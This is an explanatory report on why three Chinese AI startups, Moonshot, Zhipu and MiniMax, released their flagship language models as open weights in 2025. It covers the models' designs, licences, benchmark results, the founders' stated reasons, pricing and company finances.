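# Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax: why three Chinese AI startups released their leading models as open weights in 2025

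## The three companies and the models they opened in 2025

Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Before 2025, all three sold their best models mainly as closed services, available only through their own apps and paid interfaces. Within six weeks in the summer of 2025, each released its strongest language model for anyone to download: MiniMax-M1 on 16 June, Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 11 July and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 on 28 July.

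A model has open weights if anyone may download its weights, under whatever licence the developer attaches. Weights are the numbers learned in training that turn input text into output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer, and can train it further for their own purposes. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. Developers price API use by the token, which is a word or piece of a word.

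"Open source" is a narrower term, for which the Open Source Initiative, an American nonprofit, maintains a ten-point definition. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both meet it and let anyone use, change and resell the material for any purpose, provided they keep the legal notices. AI companies use the term more loosely. MiniMax called its model "open-weight" in its technical report, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), but "open-source" in its announcement of 16 June (MiniMax, 2025). Even an MIT licence covers only what the developer releases. None of the three companies published all the text it had trained on, so outsiders can run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch.

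A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a blog post from the day of K2's release, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that the model's files totaled 958.52 gigabytes. A developer he quoted had run a compressed copy on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Many customers who want such a model will still rent access to it.

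### The companies and what they had opened before

Zhipu is the oldest of the three. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded it in Beijing in 2019 as a spin-out from Tsinghua University, and in 2025 it began to call itself Z.ai in English. Its main product is the GLM family of language models, which it sold to businesses and public bodies. Before GLM-4.5, Zhipu charged for its best models, though it had offered smaller ones as free downloads for years. Its project page, *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), dates the release of the open GLM-4-9B models, which have 9 billion parameters, to June 2024. For the commercial GLM models, the page directs readers to a separate site, bigmodel.cn.

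Willison, in his blog post *GLM-4.5*, described the older GLM releases as carrying a custom licence that was not open source. Zhipu dropped that licence on 15 April 2025, when its press release *Z.ai Unveils New GLM Open-Source Models with World-Class Reasoning Performance* announced a new series of 9-billion and 32-billion-parameter models under the MIT licence. This was about three months before Zhipu changed which models it was willing to release openly.

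Yan Junjie and other former researchers from the computer-vision company SenseTime founded the Shanghai company MiniMax in December 2021. It became known for its consumer apps: Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, in which people chat with invented characters, and the video generator Hailuo AI. Its early language models, the abab series, were closed. On 15 January 2025, half a year before the other two companies opened their flagship models, MiniMax released the weights of its own flagship, MiniMax-Text-01, and of a sister model that also takes images as input.

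MiniMax opened its models on 15 January 2025, five days before DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, released its open reasoning model R1. R1's commercial success therefore cannot have prompted MiniMax's decision, although it is the obvious candidate to explain why DeepSeek's rivals opened their models. DeepSeek's earlier work may still have influenced MiniMax. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report for the January models, already listed DeepSeek-V3, R1's predecessor, among the leading open models.

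Moonshot was the youngest and most closed of the three companies. Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google Brain and Meta, founded it in Beijing in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. It launched its chatbot, Kimi, that October. Kimi drew attention for the length of the documents it could read, which was 200,000 Chinese characters at first and, according to the company, 2 million in March 2024. Moonshot sold priority access to Kimi in tiers and offered its models over an API. When it announced its reasoning model Kimi K1.5 on 20 January 2025, the same day as DeepSeek's R1, it published a paper on the method but did not release the weights.

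Moonshot did open some smaller models in the first half of 2025. Moonlight, with 16 billion parameters, came out of a test of Muon, a training method that Moonshot later used for K2. Kimi-VL, which handles images, and Kimi-Dev, for programming, were both released under the MIT licence. These were research models and specialised tools, and none of them powered the company's main product. Opening K2 was therefore a much bigger change for Moonshot than opening M1 was for MiniMax.

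### The three releases

All three models use a design called mixture of experts. It splits large parts of the network into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. K2 has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and routes each token to 8 of them. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory a host needs, while the much smaller number active for each token largely determines how much computation that token requires. In the table, context length means how much text the model can work with at once.

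| | MiniMax-M1 | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 16 June 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 28 July 2025 |
| Total parameters | 456 billion | 1.04 trillion | 355 billion |
| Active parameters | 45.9 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Context length | 1 million tokens | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Published versions | Two reasoning models, with thinking budgets of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens | Base and instruct | Base and finished model, plus the smaller GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion total, 12 billion active) |
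| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT with an added clause | MIT |

A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow requests. Companies that want to build something of their own often prefer the base model because it reflects fewer of the original developer's choices, so a developer that publishes it gives away more.

MiniMax built M1 from its January release, MiniMax-Text-01, by training it on another 7.5 trillion tokens and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. M1's million-token context comes from the older model's unusual attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. For a text of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, standard attention compares every token with every other in an N-by-N table, so the work grows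 with the square of the length. MiniMax's "lightning attention" changes the order of the multiplications so that the main intermediate result is a d-by-d table, and the work grows only in proportion to N. One layer of standard attention follows every seven layers of lightning attention. MiniMax calculated that M1 needs about a quarter as much computation as R1 to write 100,000 tokens.

MiniMax also advertised a training cost of $534,700. This covers only the rental of 512 Nvidia H800 chips for the three weeks of reinforcement learning, at about two dollars per chip per hour. It excludes the cost of the extra training on 7.5 trillion tokens and everything MiniMax had spent on MiniMax-Text-01. Both published versions are finished reasoning models, although the 40,000-token version comes from an intermediate stage of the other's training. MiniMax released no base model with them.

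Moonshot went further with K2 and published both the base and the instruct version. It trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens and described the process at length in its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). To teach K2 to use software tools, for example, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. It then had language models invent agents and tasks for these tools, simulated the agents at work, and kept only the runs that an automated judge approved. A competitor could copy this method, but Moonshot did not release the training examples it produced or the 15.5 trillion tokens. The report gives little more about those tokens than four broad categories: web text, code, mathematics and knowledge.

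GLM-4.5 was the most complete of these releases. Zhipu and Tsinghua University trained it on 23 trillion tokens, according to their joint technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025). The model can either reason at length before it answers or reply at once. Besides the base and finished versions, Zhipu published the smaller Air model, its evaluation code, and slime, the software it had used for reinforcement learning. It also released the records of its models' attempts at 52 coding tasks. Air is the version that individuals could realistically run. Willison ran a heavily compressed copy on his laptop, using 48 gigabytes of memory. Zhipu, too, kept its training text private.

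### The clause in Moonshot's licence

Kimi K2 is the only one of the three releases that fails the open-source test. *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in ScanCode LicenseDB's public catalogue of software licences, reproduces its licence, which is the ordinary MIT licence with one sentence added at the end. If a commercial product or service uses K2 and has more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue, its owner must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" on the user interface. The duty also covers models derived from K2, so it still applies if a company trains the model further and renames it.

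Moonshot charged no fee and required no permission, and few products earn 20 million dollars a month. ScanCode's catalogue lists the licence as "Permissive", the same category as MIT. Still, Willison judged K2 to be open weights and not open source because of this sentence. He did not say which part of the open-source definition it breaks, but it is probably the rule that a licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of activity. Requiring on-screen credit is probably acceptable in itself, since the Open Source Initiative approved a licence with such a requirement, the Common Public Attribution License, in 2007. But Moonshot's requirement applies only to commercial products above a certain size, so users of the same weights can face different terms.

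Moonshot wanted to be named if a very large company built on its work, and it made this a condition of use. The condition hardly matters to a hobbyist or a small firm. Zhipu and MiniMax attached no such condition to GLM-4.5 and M1.

### How good the models were

In mid-2025, all three companies presented their models as close to the best in the world. By late 2026 they had replaced all of these models, and the best open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, were some months behind the strongest closed American ones.

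All three companies reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. For each problem, the model has to fix a fault in an existing program, and the score is the percentage of problems solved. Each company also listed its rivals' scores, so the tables can be compared.

| Model | In *MiniMax-M1* | In *Kimi K2* | In *GLM-4.5* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 (80K) | 56.0 | – | – |
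| Kimi K2 | – | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | – | – | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 57.6 | – | 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2 | – | 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 54.6 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 72.7 | 70.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 67.8 |

R1-0528 (DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each score 16 to 18 points higher or lower depending on whose table they appear in, which is reason to be careful with such numbers. Much of the difference probably comes from the scaffold, the software that feeds the model files and applies its edits. Zhipu used a scaffold called OpenHands and capped each attempt at 100 steps. MiniMax used a modified version of Agentless, which leads the model through a fixed sequence and gives it less freedom to explore. In Moonshot's own tests, K2 scored 65.8 when it could work freely with a command line and an editor, and 51.8 in an Agentless set-up.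 So M1's 56.0 and K2's 65.8 do not show that K2 was ten points better at programming, and may not show that it was better at all.

K2's result is better supported than most because Zhipu, a direct competitor, reported nearly the same score for it as Moonshot did. K2 scored well above GPT-4.1, then one of OpenAI's main models for programmers, and about seven points below Anthropic's two Claude models.

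In other subjects, Moonshot chose a comparison that favored K2. K2 has no thinking mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Moonshot turned that mode off in every rival it tested. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, K2 scored 69.6 and Claude Opus 4 scored 48.2. In MiniMax's table, with thinking on, Opus 4 scored 76.0 and OpenAI's o3 scored 91.6. K2's lead in mathematics was therefore over models with thinking turned off. Moonshot disclosed this, and the comparison is reasonable for buyers who want quick, cheap answers.

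The main outside evidence on K2 came from the LMSYS Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. On 17 July 2025, six days after its release, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models. Moonshot reported the ranking but did not influence the votes. The ranking was based on only a little over 3,000 votes, and voters reward pleasing answers as well as correct ones, so it is good evidence that people liked K2 but weaker evidence of its ability to do hard technical work.

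Zhipu's main claim was that GLM-4.5 ranked third, behind o3 and xAI's Grok 4, in an average of 12 benchmarks that Zhipu had picked and run itself. GLM-4.5 came second on tasks that require using tools or browsing the web, and third on coding, behind the two Claude models. On the seven reasoning benchmarks it came sixth of the eight models in the table, below two other open Chinese models, R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 14.4, while Grok 4 scored 23.9. When GLM-4.5 came out, Willison noted that he had seen no independent benchmarks yet, and that Zhipu had left the open models of the American company Meta and the French company Mistral out of its comparison. In Zhipu's own trial against K2 on the 52 coding tasks, GLM-4.5 won 53.9 per cent of the comparisons.

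The case for M1 was the weakest. MiniMax advertised it as a top-tier open model that approached the leading foreign ones. But in MiniMax's own results, R1-0528, an open model released a few weeks earlier, beat M1 on AIME 2024 (91.4 to 86.0), the programming test LiveCodeBench (73.1 to 65.0), graduate-level science questions (81.0 to 70.0) and, narrowly, SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax conceded in its technical report that M1 trailed R1-0528 in mathematics and competitive programming. Six weeks later, Zhipu judged that GLM-4.5-Air matched or exceeded M1 with less than a quarter of its parameters.

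M1 was strong on long documents. On a test of finding particular items in a 128,000-token text, it scored 73.4, against 56.5 for o3 and 76.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also worked at a million tokens, a length at which Gemini was the only rival with a score in MiniMax's table. "Frontier-class" was accurate for M1 in long-document work and little else. For K2 and GLM-4.5, the term was fair in coding and tool use but generous in mathematics and science.

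## The reasons founders and staff gave

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has publicly argued for openness since January 2025. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, explained his company's decision to a newspaper on the day GLM-4.5 came out. A developer on Moonshot's Kimi team explained that company's reasons in a personal blog post in July 2025. The developer was franker than either executive, but may not have known why the founders chose open weights.

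### MiniMax: from a technology brand to a sales argument

In January 2025, just after MiniMax had opened its first models, Yan said that if the company could start again, "we would have gone open source on day one". The remark appears in KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025), a translation of an article from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr.

He wanted MiniMax to have a "technology brand" because he thought technical progress drove the industry more than anything else. Until then the company had been known for its apps, which do little for that kind of reputation, since someone chatting with an invented character on Talkie need not know which model writes the replies. Releasing the weights lets engineers download the model and examine its lightning attention.

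Yan also said Chinese AI companies wrongly believed that more users would make a model improve faster, and were spending enormous sums to buy traffic. KrASIA did not present this as a reason for opening models, but it affects how much a company loses by opening one. When people run a model elsewhere, its developer gives up conversations it could have used to improve the next model, but that loss is much smaller if most conversations add little. Yan was not making excuses for having few users, since Talkie reportedly had 29.77 million monthly users in December 2024.

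MiniMax's researchers had a simpler motive, according to Olive Song, who works on reinforcement learning there. In an interview from the winter of 2025–26, included in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Intelligence with Everyone*, she said her team had always wanted to publish weights because they admired the open-source community and believed they could build better models with it. They test their models in other people's open-source agent software and read its code for ideas. They also work with vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models.

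Song also acknowledged that fewer people use the API when the weights are free, though she said that, as a researcher, she could not speak confidently about company strategy. She said people could use a published model in ways MiniMax could not control, and that she did not know how to fully handle this.

Some of the benefit she described does not depend on open weights. MiniMax collects problems that users find after each release and assigns them to the people working on the next model. OpenAI or Anthropic can do the same with a closed model. Outsiders do need the weights to change the model itself, a point Yan later emphasized.

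By November 2026 Yan's case had become more commercial. He was speaking on the podcast of Scottish Mortgage, a British investment trust that had taken part in MiniMax's stock market flotation, so he had investors to persuade. He said that openness helped sales rather than replacing them, and gave MiniMax's open video model, H3, as his example. According to 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the podcast, Yan said that people had downloaded H3 about 25 million times in a month and had built some 300 open models on it in its first two weeks. The American company fal.ai had trained one version further until it could produce five seconds of video in three seconds. Other developers used such models for a live stream that runs all day and changes with viewers' requests.

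These are Yan's own figures, but the fal.ai case illustrates his point well, because an outside company did work that MiniMax had not done. Yan also argued that businesses and governments like open weights because they can run the model on their own machines and keep control of their data. But the commentary in 网易's *MiniMax创始人罕见公开访谈* (2026) added that downloads must still turn into API revenue and corporate customers.

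Yan also made a moral argument, saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too important to belong to one company, country or organisation. By AGI he meant AI that can develop new theories and that new scientific breakthroughs mainly depend on. *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (汤, 2026) reported that he prefers the slogan "Intelligence with everyone" to "Intelligence for everyone", because he thinks users, developers and researchers should help build the technology as well as benefit from it. He said MiniMax planned to keep releasing open models until someone achieves AGI.

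MiniMax's CEO has put some of his own money behind his commitment to openness. *MiniMax raises $2bn as its CEO forgoes pay until AGI* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he promised to take no salary until AGI and pledged 5 per cent of his shares to staff and open source. Giving up money is stronger evidence of commitment than words alone. But MiniMax was raising money after a crash in its share price, when a founder has good reason to look committed. His plan to stay open also lasts only until AGI, when a model would be most valuable to keep.

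### Moonshot: attention, free labour and nowhere to hide

The Kimi developer wrote in Chinese. Kellogg posted passages from a ChatGPT translation in *fascinating blog by a developer on K2*, a thread on the social network Bluesky, so the English wording is not the developer's own. The developer gave three reasons for opening K2.

The developer's first reason was reputation. The developer believed K2 would have received far less attention as a closed service, and might even have been criticised like xAI's Grok 4, which the developer thought had done well. K2 did attract attention. On 24 July 2025, 13 days after the release, Nature ran a news story by Gibney (2025), *'Another DeepSeek moment'*. *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, made the same comparison and argued that much of the Western world needed to change its expectations.

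It is harder to say how much of this came from the open weights, because K2 was also stronger than any model Moonshot had released before. The launch of K1.5 offers a rough comparison. Moonshot announced that closed model on the same day that DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, but only R1 became world news. The two models differed in other ways, including DeepSeek's much-discussed low costs, but a Moonshot employee could reasonably have concluded that openness gets a company noticed.

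Reputation is a commercial motive as well as a principle, because a startup that engineers talk about finds it easier to hire, raise money and sell API access. The naming clause in K2's licence fits this motive.

The developer's next reason was that outsiders would do work that Moonshot had too few people to do. The developer wrote that within 24 hours of the release, the community had produced a 4-bit version and a version for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. The 4-bit version stores each weight in four bits instead of the roughly eight used in K2's original files, which roughly halves the memory needed but loses some precision. Willison's post from release day supports this timing, since it mentioned a compressed copy running on Apple desktops.

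This is the best supported of the three reasons, although such conversions make a model easier to run, not more capable. Outsiders can also contribute computing power. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions after three days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The magazine argued that opening a model lets a company benefit from other companies' computers. The developer had not mentioned this benefit in 2025, and it may matter more to a company short of chips than a quick conversion for Apple machines does.

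The remaining reason, which the developer considered the most important, was that publishing the weights holds a company to a higher technical standard. The argument starts with closed chatbots, whose users see only the question they type and the answer they get. In between, the company can sort each request into a category and send it to a model tuned for that category. It can also add hand-written instructions or take the request through a fixed series of steps and checks, and to the user the whole system still looks like one clever model.

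The developer had heard rumours that some large, unnamed companies ran dozens of models behind a single interface, with hundreds of categories and countless workflows, and called the result a mixture of experts. That would misuse the term, which refers to parts of a single network. The argument does not depend on the rumours being true. The developer conceded that such a system is a natural choice for a company that puts its app first, and that it costs far less than making one model good at everything.

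People who download K2's published weights don't get this machinery. They connect the model to their own software and tools, so their copy lacks any ability that existed only in Moonshot's workflows. The company therefore has to train such abilities into the model. Kellogg connected this with the way Moonshot taught K2 to use tools. The team had considered training it on particular programs, but some, such as the 3D graphics program Blender, need installing and others need a login. It used artificial tools instead so that K2 would learn to use whatever tools it was given.

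There is some evidence that outsiders do check, since Zhipu tested K2 on SWE-bench Verified and got a result close to Moonshot's own. But rivals reported widely different scores for R1-0528, also an open model, so being able to test the bare model does not settle how good it is. Open weights also do not stop a developer from training a model to do well on popular benchmarks, so the argument works against hidden workflows but is much weaker against other ways of making a model look good.

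The developer also gave competitive reasons, writing that building workflows would make a startup like Kimi "increasingly mediocre", and that it could never match big companies whose product managers polish every button. Releasing open weights let Moonshot compete on the quality of a single model rather than on the finished app, where ByteDance and Alibaba could outspend it. Yan has reportedly made a shorter version of the same case. BestHub's *How MiniMax’s Linear‑Attention Architecture Is Redefining Long‑Context AI Models*, a secondhand account on a website for programmers, reports that he told an interviewer that opening models forces his team to innovate more efficiently.

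### Zhipu: science and national strategy

When the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* asked Zhang Peng on 28 July 2025 why Zhipu had opened GLM-4.5, he said that openness was a major strategic direction for academic research and for the country. He added that Zhipu timed each open release carefully. He thought that opening a model at that point could prompt companies and universities to rethink how AI was developing and the prospects for AGI, and might even help them find the next computing paradigm.

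He also presented the decision as a continuation of Zhipu's long-standing practice. In 2022 it had openly released a base model with around 100 billion parameters, which he said Apple and OpenAI had downloaded to study. In early 2023 it had released a 6-billion-parameter model that could run on a laptop. His point is fair, because Zhipu had the longest record of open releases of the three companies and, as a spin-out from Tsinghua University, had more reason than most to think like a research group. Its release of slime, its reinforcement learning software, with GLM-4.5 also fits the academic motive, because other researchers could use it to train their own models.

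Zhang's account of the timing was too general to show what had changed since 2024, when science and national strategy were just as important but Zhipu was charging for its best models. The setting may have influenced his emphasis. The US government had just published an AI action plan, the *Global Times* asked him about it in the same interview, and a Chinese executive speaking to a state-run newspaper has good reason to mention the national interest. He did not say that any official had asked Zhipu to open the model.

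Zhang contrasted Zhipu with OpenAI, which he called fully closed. He said Zhipu used openness to advance science and technology and to bring companies, universities and research institutes together. In the same answer, he stressed that Zhipu was concentrating on improving its strongest base model. He did not promise that every future model would be open.

### Conviction or imitation

All three companies may instead have copied DeepSeek. R1 came too late to explain MiniMax's decision, but DeepSeek had released V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December, both with open weights. Yan may have been following DeepSeek's example before most of the world had heard of the company. His "day one" remark shows that he came to regret staying closed, but it doesn't explain why he changed his mind.

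The case for imitation of DeepSeek is stronger for Moonshot and Zhipu. The Kimi developer's reasons all applied just as much in January 2025, when Moonshot kept K1.5 closed, as in July, when it opened K2. Zhang's reasons for Zhipu also applied equally at both times. The stated reasons can explain why a company might want to open its models, but not why these two opened their flagships in the summer of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 explains the timing better, because it showed how much attention an open Chinese model could win. The stated reasons could still be sincere. If Moonshot wanted reputation and had just watched a rival gain it by publishing weights, doing the same was a sensible way to pursue it.

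A more cynical explanation is that openness suits any company that is behind. A market leader that publishes its weights risks losing sales to firms that could offer the same model for less, but a company with the fifth-best model and a name few foreigners recognise risks little, because few customers would have paid for the closed version anyway. On this view, a company will keep to its principles about openness only until it catches up. KrASIA noted that AI companies more often go from open to closed, and gave OpenAI as the example. Yan accepts that Chinese companies are behind. In December 2025 he told Lawrence Burns, the Scottish Mortgage manager who later interviewed him, that China's best models reached about 95 per cent of the performance of America's best at a tenth of the cost. In November 2026 he said the last 5 per cent might be harder than everything before it, as 字母榜 reported.

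The companies' best reply draws on the Kimi developer's argument about hidden workflows. A company that is behind also has a reason to hide it, and a closed chatbot makes that easier. Moonshot could have covered K2's weaknesses with the kind of hidden workflows the developer described, at lower cost, and kept up goodwill with small open models, as it had done that spring. Instead, it published its flagship, so anyone could measure it against Claude. Being behind also makes outside help more valuable, so a company can need that help and still sincerely believe in openness. But none of the three has yet had to decide whether to give away the best model in the world.

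## Prices, funding and how an open model earns money

How much a company gives up by opening a model depends on the price it could have charged for a closed version. In China, that price had been falling for more than a year by the summer of 2025.

### The price war and R1

On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released V2 with open weights. It charged 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends, and 2 yuan per million tokens of output, the text the model writes. Baidu then charged 120 yuan per million output tokens for its Wenxin 4.0 model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. On 11 May Zhipu cut the price of GLM-3-Turbo from 5 yuan to 1. ByteDance set a price of 0.8 yuan on 15 May, and on 21 May Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5. Baidu responded four hours later by making two models free, KrASIA reported. Tencent and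 iFlytek also made models free, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*.

Most of the free models were small, and a developer could still charge for its best model. In June 2024, when Zhipu announced its second price cut in a month, its most advanced model cost 1 yuan per 10,000 input tokens, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI announces second price cut in a month* (2024). That is 100 yuan per million tokens, a hundred times DeepSeek's price.

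Chatbot apps were mostly free, and their makers competed for users through advertising. Moonshot began spending heavily on ads, and others followed. KrASIA reported in January 2025 that the top ten Chinese apps had placed more than 6.25 million advertisements, worth roughly 1.5 billion yuan ($210 million) at market rates. By comparison, Zhipu's revenue for 2024 was about 312 million yuan.

In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 undercut both businesses. It was good enough to compete with the best closed Chinese models, DeepSeek's app was free, and any company could run the weights itself. Within weeks Tencent and Baidu, which had their own models, had added R1 to their products. Few closed Chinese models were clearly better than R1, so most were no longer worth paying much for.

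Moonshot's Kimi app had attracted more than 20 million monthly users, but by the end of 2025 it had about 9 million, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI* (2026), a profile by a company that researches private firms. In February 2025 Chinese media reported that Moonshot had cut its advertising budget sharply and paused placements in several Android app stores. The users it had gained through advertising could leave freely, and DeepSeek had attracted its own with hardly any advertising. Releasing K2's weights that July did not bring back Kimi's lost users, so any benefit Moonshot got from openness came outside the chatbot market.

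### What the new models cost

The table shows the developers' international list prices at launch, in US dollars per million tokens. The last column shows the price of a job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, a plausible mix for a coding assistant that keeps rereading files.

| Model | Price dates from | Input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 (requests up to 200,000 tokens) | June 2025 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.62 |
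| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 0.60 | 2.50 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.55 | 2.19 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 4.50 |

All three newcomers priced their models close to R1, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost five to seven times as much for the same job. The comparison is rough because reasoning models use more tokens per answer and developers discount input they have already processed. Inside China, Zhipu advertised GLM-4.5 from 0.8 yuan per million tokens for input and 2 yuan for output, about what DeepSeek had charged for V2 fourteen months earlier.

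At these prices, keeping the weights secret protected less income than it would have in early 2024. It still protected some, because no other company could sell the model.

### Who collects the money

A developer of open models can earn money in four main ways. It can sell access to the model through its own API. It can sell subscriptions, such as Zhipu's GLM Coding Plan, which gives programmers a usage allowance for a regular fee. It can install the model on a client's own machines and charge for the licence, adaptation and support. It can also charge third-party hosts, which run the weights on their own chips and sell access.

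Zhipu's revenue from installing models on clients' premises more than doubled in 2025, to 533.9 million yuan, as Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, even though R1 and GLM-4.5 were both released as free downloads that year. Installation had made up 84.8 per cent of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025. It looks like the business most exposed to free weights, since a client can download the model and do the work itself, but many clients were evidently willing to pay someone to do it for them.

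Developers of open models lose API revenue when other companies host those models. Some companies that sell access are only resellers, which pass each request to the developer, pay for it and keep the difference in price. A host runs the model on its own servers and keeps the whole fee. According to AGI-Signal's *免费的代价* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, the revenue belongs to whoever owns the servers. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open models for large businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to an investor cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). That is more than MiniMax's annualised revenue in August 2026. The developers didn't necessarily lose $1 billion, because many of those customers might never have bought from a Chinese company directly.

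Suppose a developer sells 100 units of use of a closed model at a price of 1 each, earning 100 before running costs. It then opens the weights. Competition lowers the price to 0.8, and half of all use moves to other hosts that pay the developer nothing. The developer now earns an average of 0.4 per unit of total use, so total use has to reach 250 units before it earns 100 again.

If the hosts hand over 30 per cent of what they collect, the developer gets another 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 per unit. It then earns 0.52 per unit in all, and use of about 192 is enough. In general

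revenue = p × U × [(1 − h) + r × h]

where p is the price, U is total use, h is the hosts' share of that use and r is the fraction of their takings that they pay the developer. Payments matter more as the leak grows. If hosts had 80 per cent of the use, the developer would need 625 units without payments and about 284 with them.

The 30 per cent share is the most Moonshot has sought from American cloud companies for Kimi K3, according to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Using one price for everyone is also fairly realistic, because Moonshot charges about $3 for input and $15 for output on K3 and several independent hosts charge nearly the same, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*.

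Payments from hosts look much better once serving costs are included. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu kept 24.6 per cent of its API revenue after the direct cost of providing the service, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). A host paying 30 per cent would leave Zhipu with more than that, and the host would buy the chips. But a host with margins as thin as Zhipu's could not afford to pay 30 per cent unless it ran the model more cheaply or charged more.

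When the three companies opened their models in 2025, none of this income was guaranteed, because the licences on M1, K2 and GLM-4.5 let hosts sell access without paying the developer. The bet was therefore closer to the 250 case. Later, in October 2026, Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, and agreed to share revenue with Zhipu according to use (吕, 2026, *智谱股价涨超5%，AWS Bedrock接入GLM-5.3并按调用量分成*). According to 钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道*, Zhipu had signed a similar agreement with Alibaba Cloud and reached an understanding with Huawei Cloud.

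### Funding and losses

None of the three could have covered its costs from sales in 2025. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that Zhipu lost 4.72 billion yuan ($683 million) that year on revenue of 724 million yuan. Excluding share-based pay, listing costs and similar items, the loss was 3.18 billion yuan. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a loss of $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million, but most of the loss came from revaluing investors' preferred shares. The adjusted loss was $251 million, only slightly more than in 2024 ($244 million), even though revenue more than doubled.

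All three depended on investors, and local governments were evidently willing to fund Zhipu while its best model was closed. In March 2025 Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from state investors in Hangzhou, 500 million from Huafa, a state-owned group in Zhuhai, and 300 million from Chengdu. Two state-owned Shanghai investors committed another 1 billion in early July, weeks before Zhipu released GLM-4.5, its open flagship. MiniMax reportedly raised almost $300 million that July, a month after releasing M1, at a valuation above $4 billion.

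Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax followed a day later. Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion ($555 million). It needed the money because it had 2.26 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025 and its operations used 3.37 billion in the next six months, according to 虎嗅网's *从Anthropic招股书，再看智谱和MiniMax的增长、估值和长期叙事* (2026). Zhipu sold more shares at HK$1,588 each in July 2026 and again at only HK$714 each in September, according to 虎嗅网's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026).

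Moonshot stayed private, and its valuation did not jump until 2026. Investors valued it at about $3.3 billion in August 2024 and $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, five months after K2. TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) covers the rise through June. In July Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to Lv (*Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion*, 2026), and Sacra reports a further round at about $50 billion in October. By then Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). Less than a year earlier, its founder had told staff that there was no hurry to go public.

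### The recovery in revenue

The companies' accounts cover full years and first halves, so subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year gives figures for the second half, the first full half-year after the release of M1, K2 and GLM-4.5.

| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, API (million yuan) | 29.1 | 161.3 | 825.2 |
| Zhipu, installation (million yuan) | 161.8 | 372.1 | 128.7 |
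| Zhipu, total (million yuan) | 190.9 | 533.4 | 953.9 |
| MiniMax, total (million US dollars) | 30.4 | 48.6 | 116.6 |

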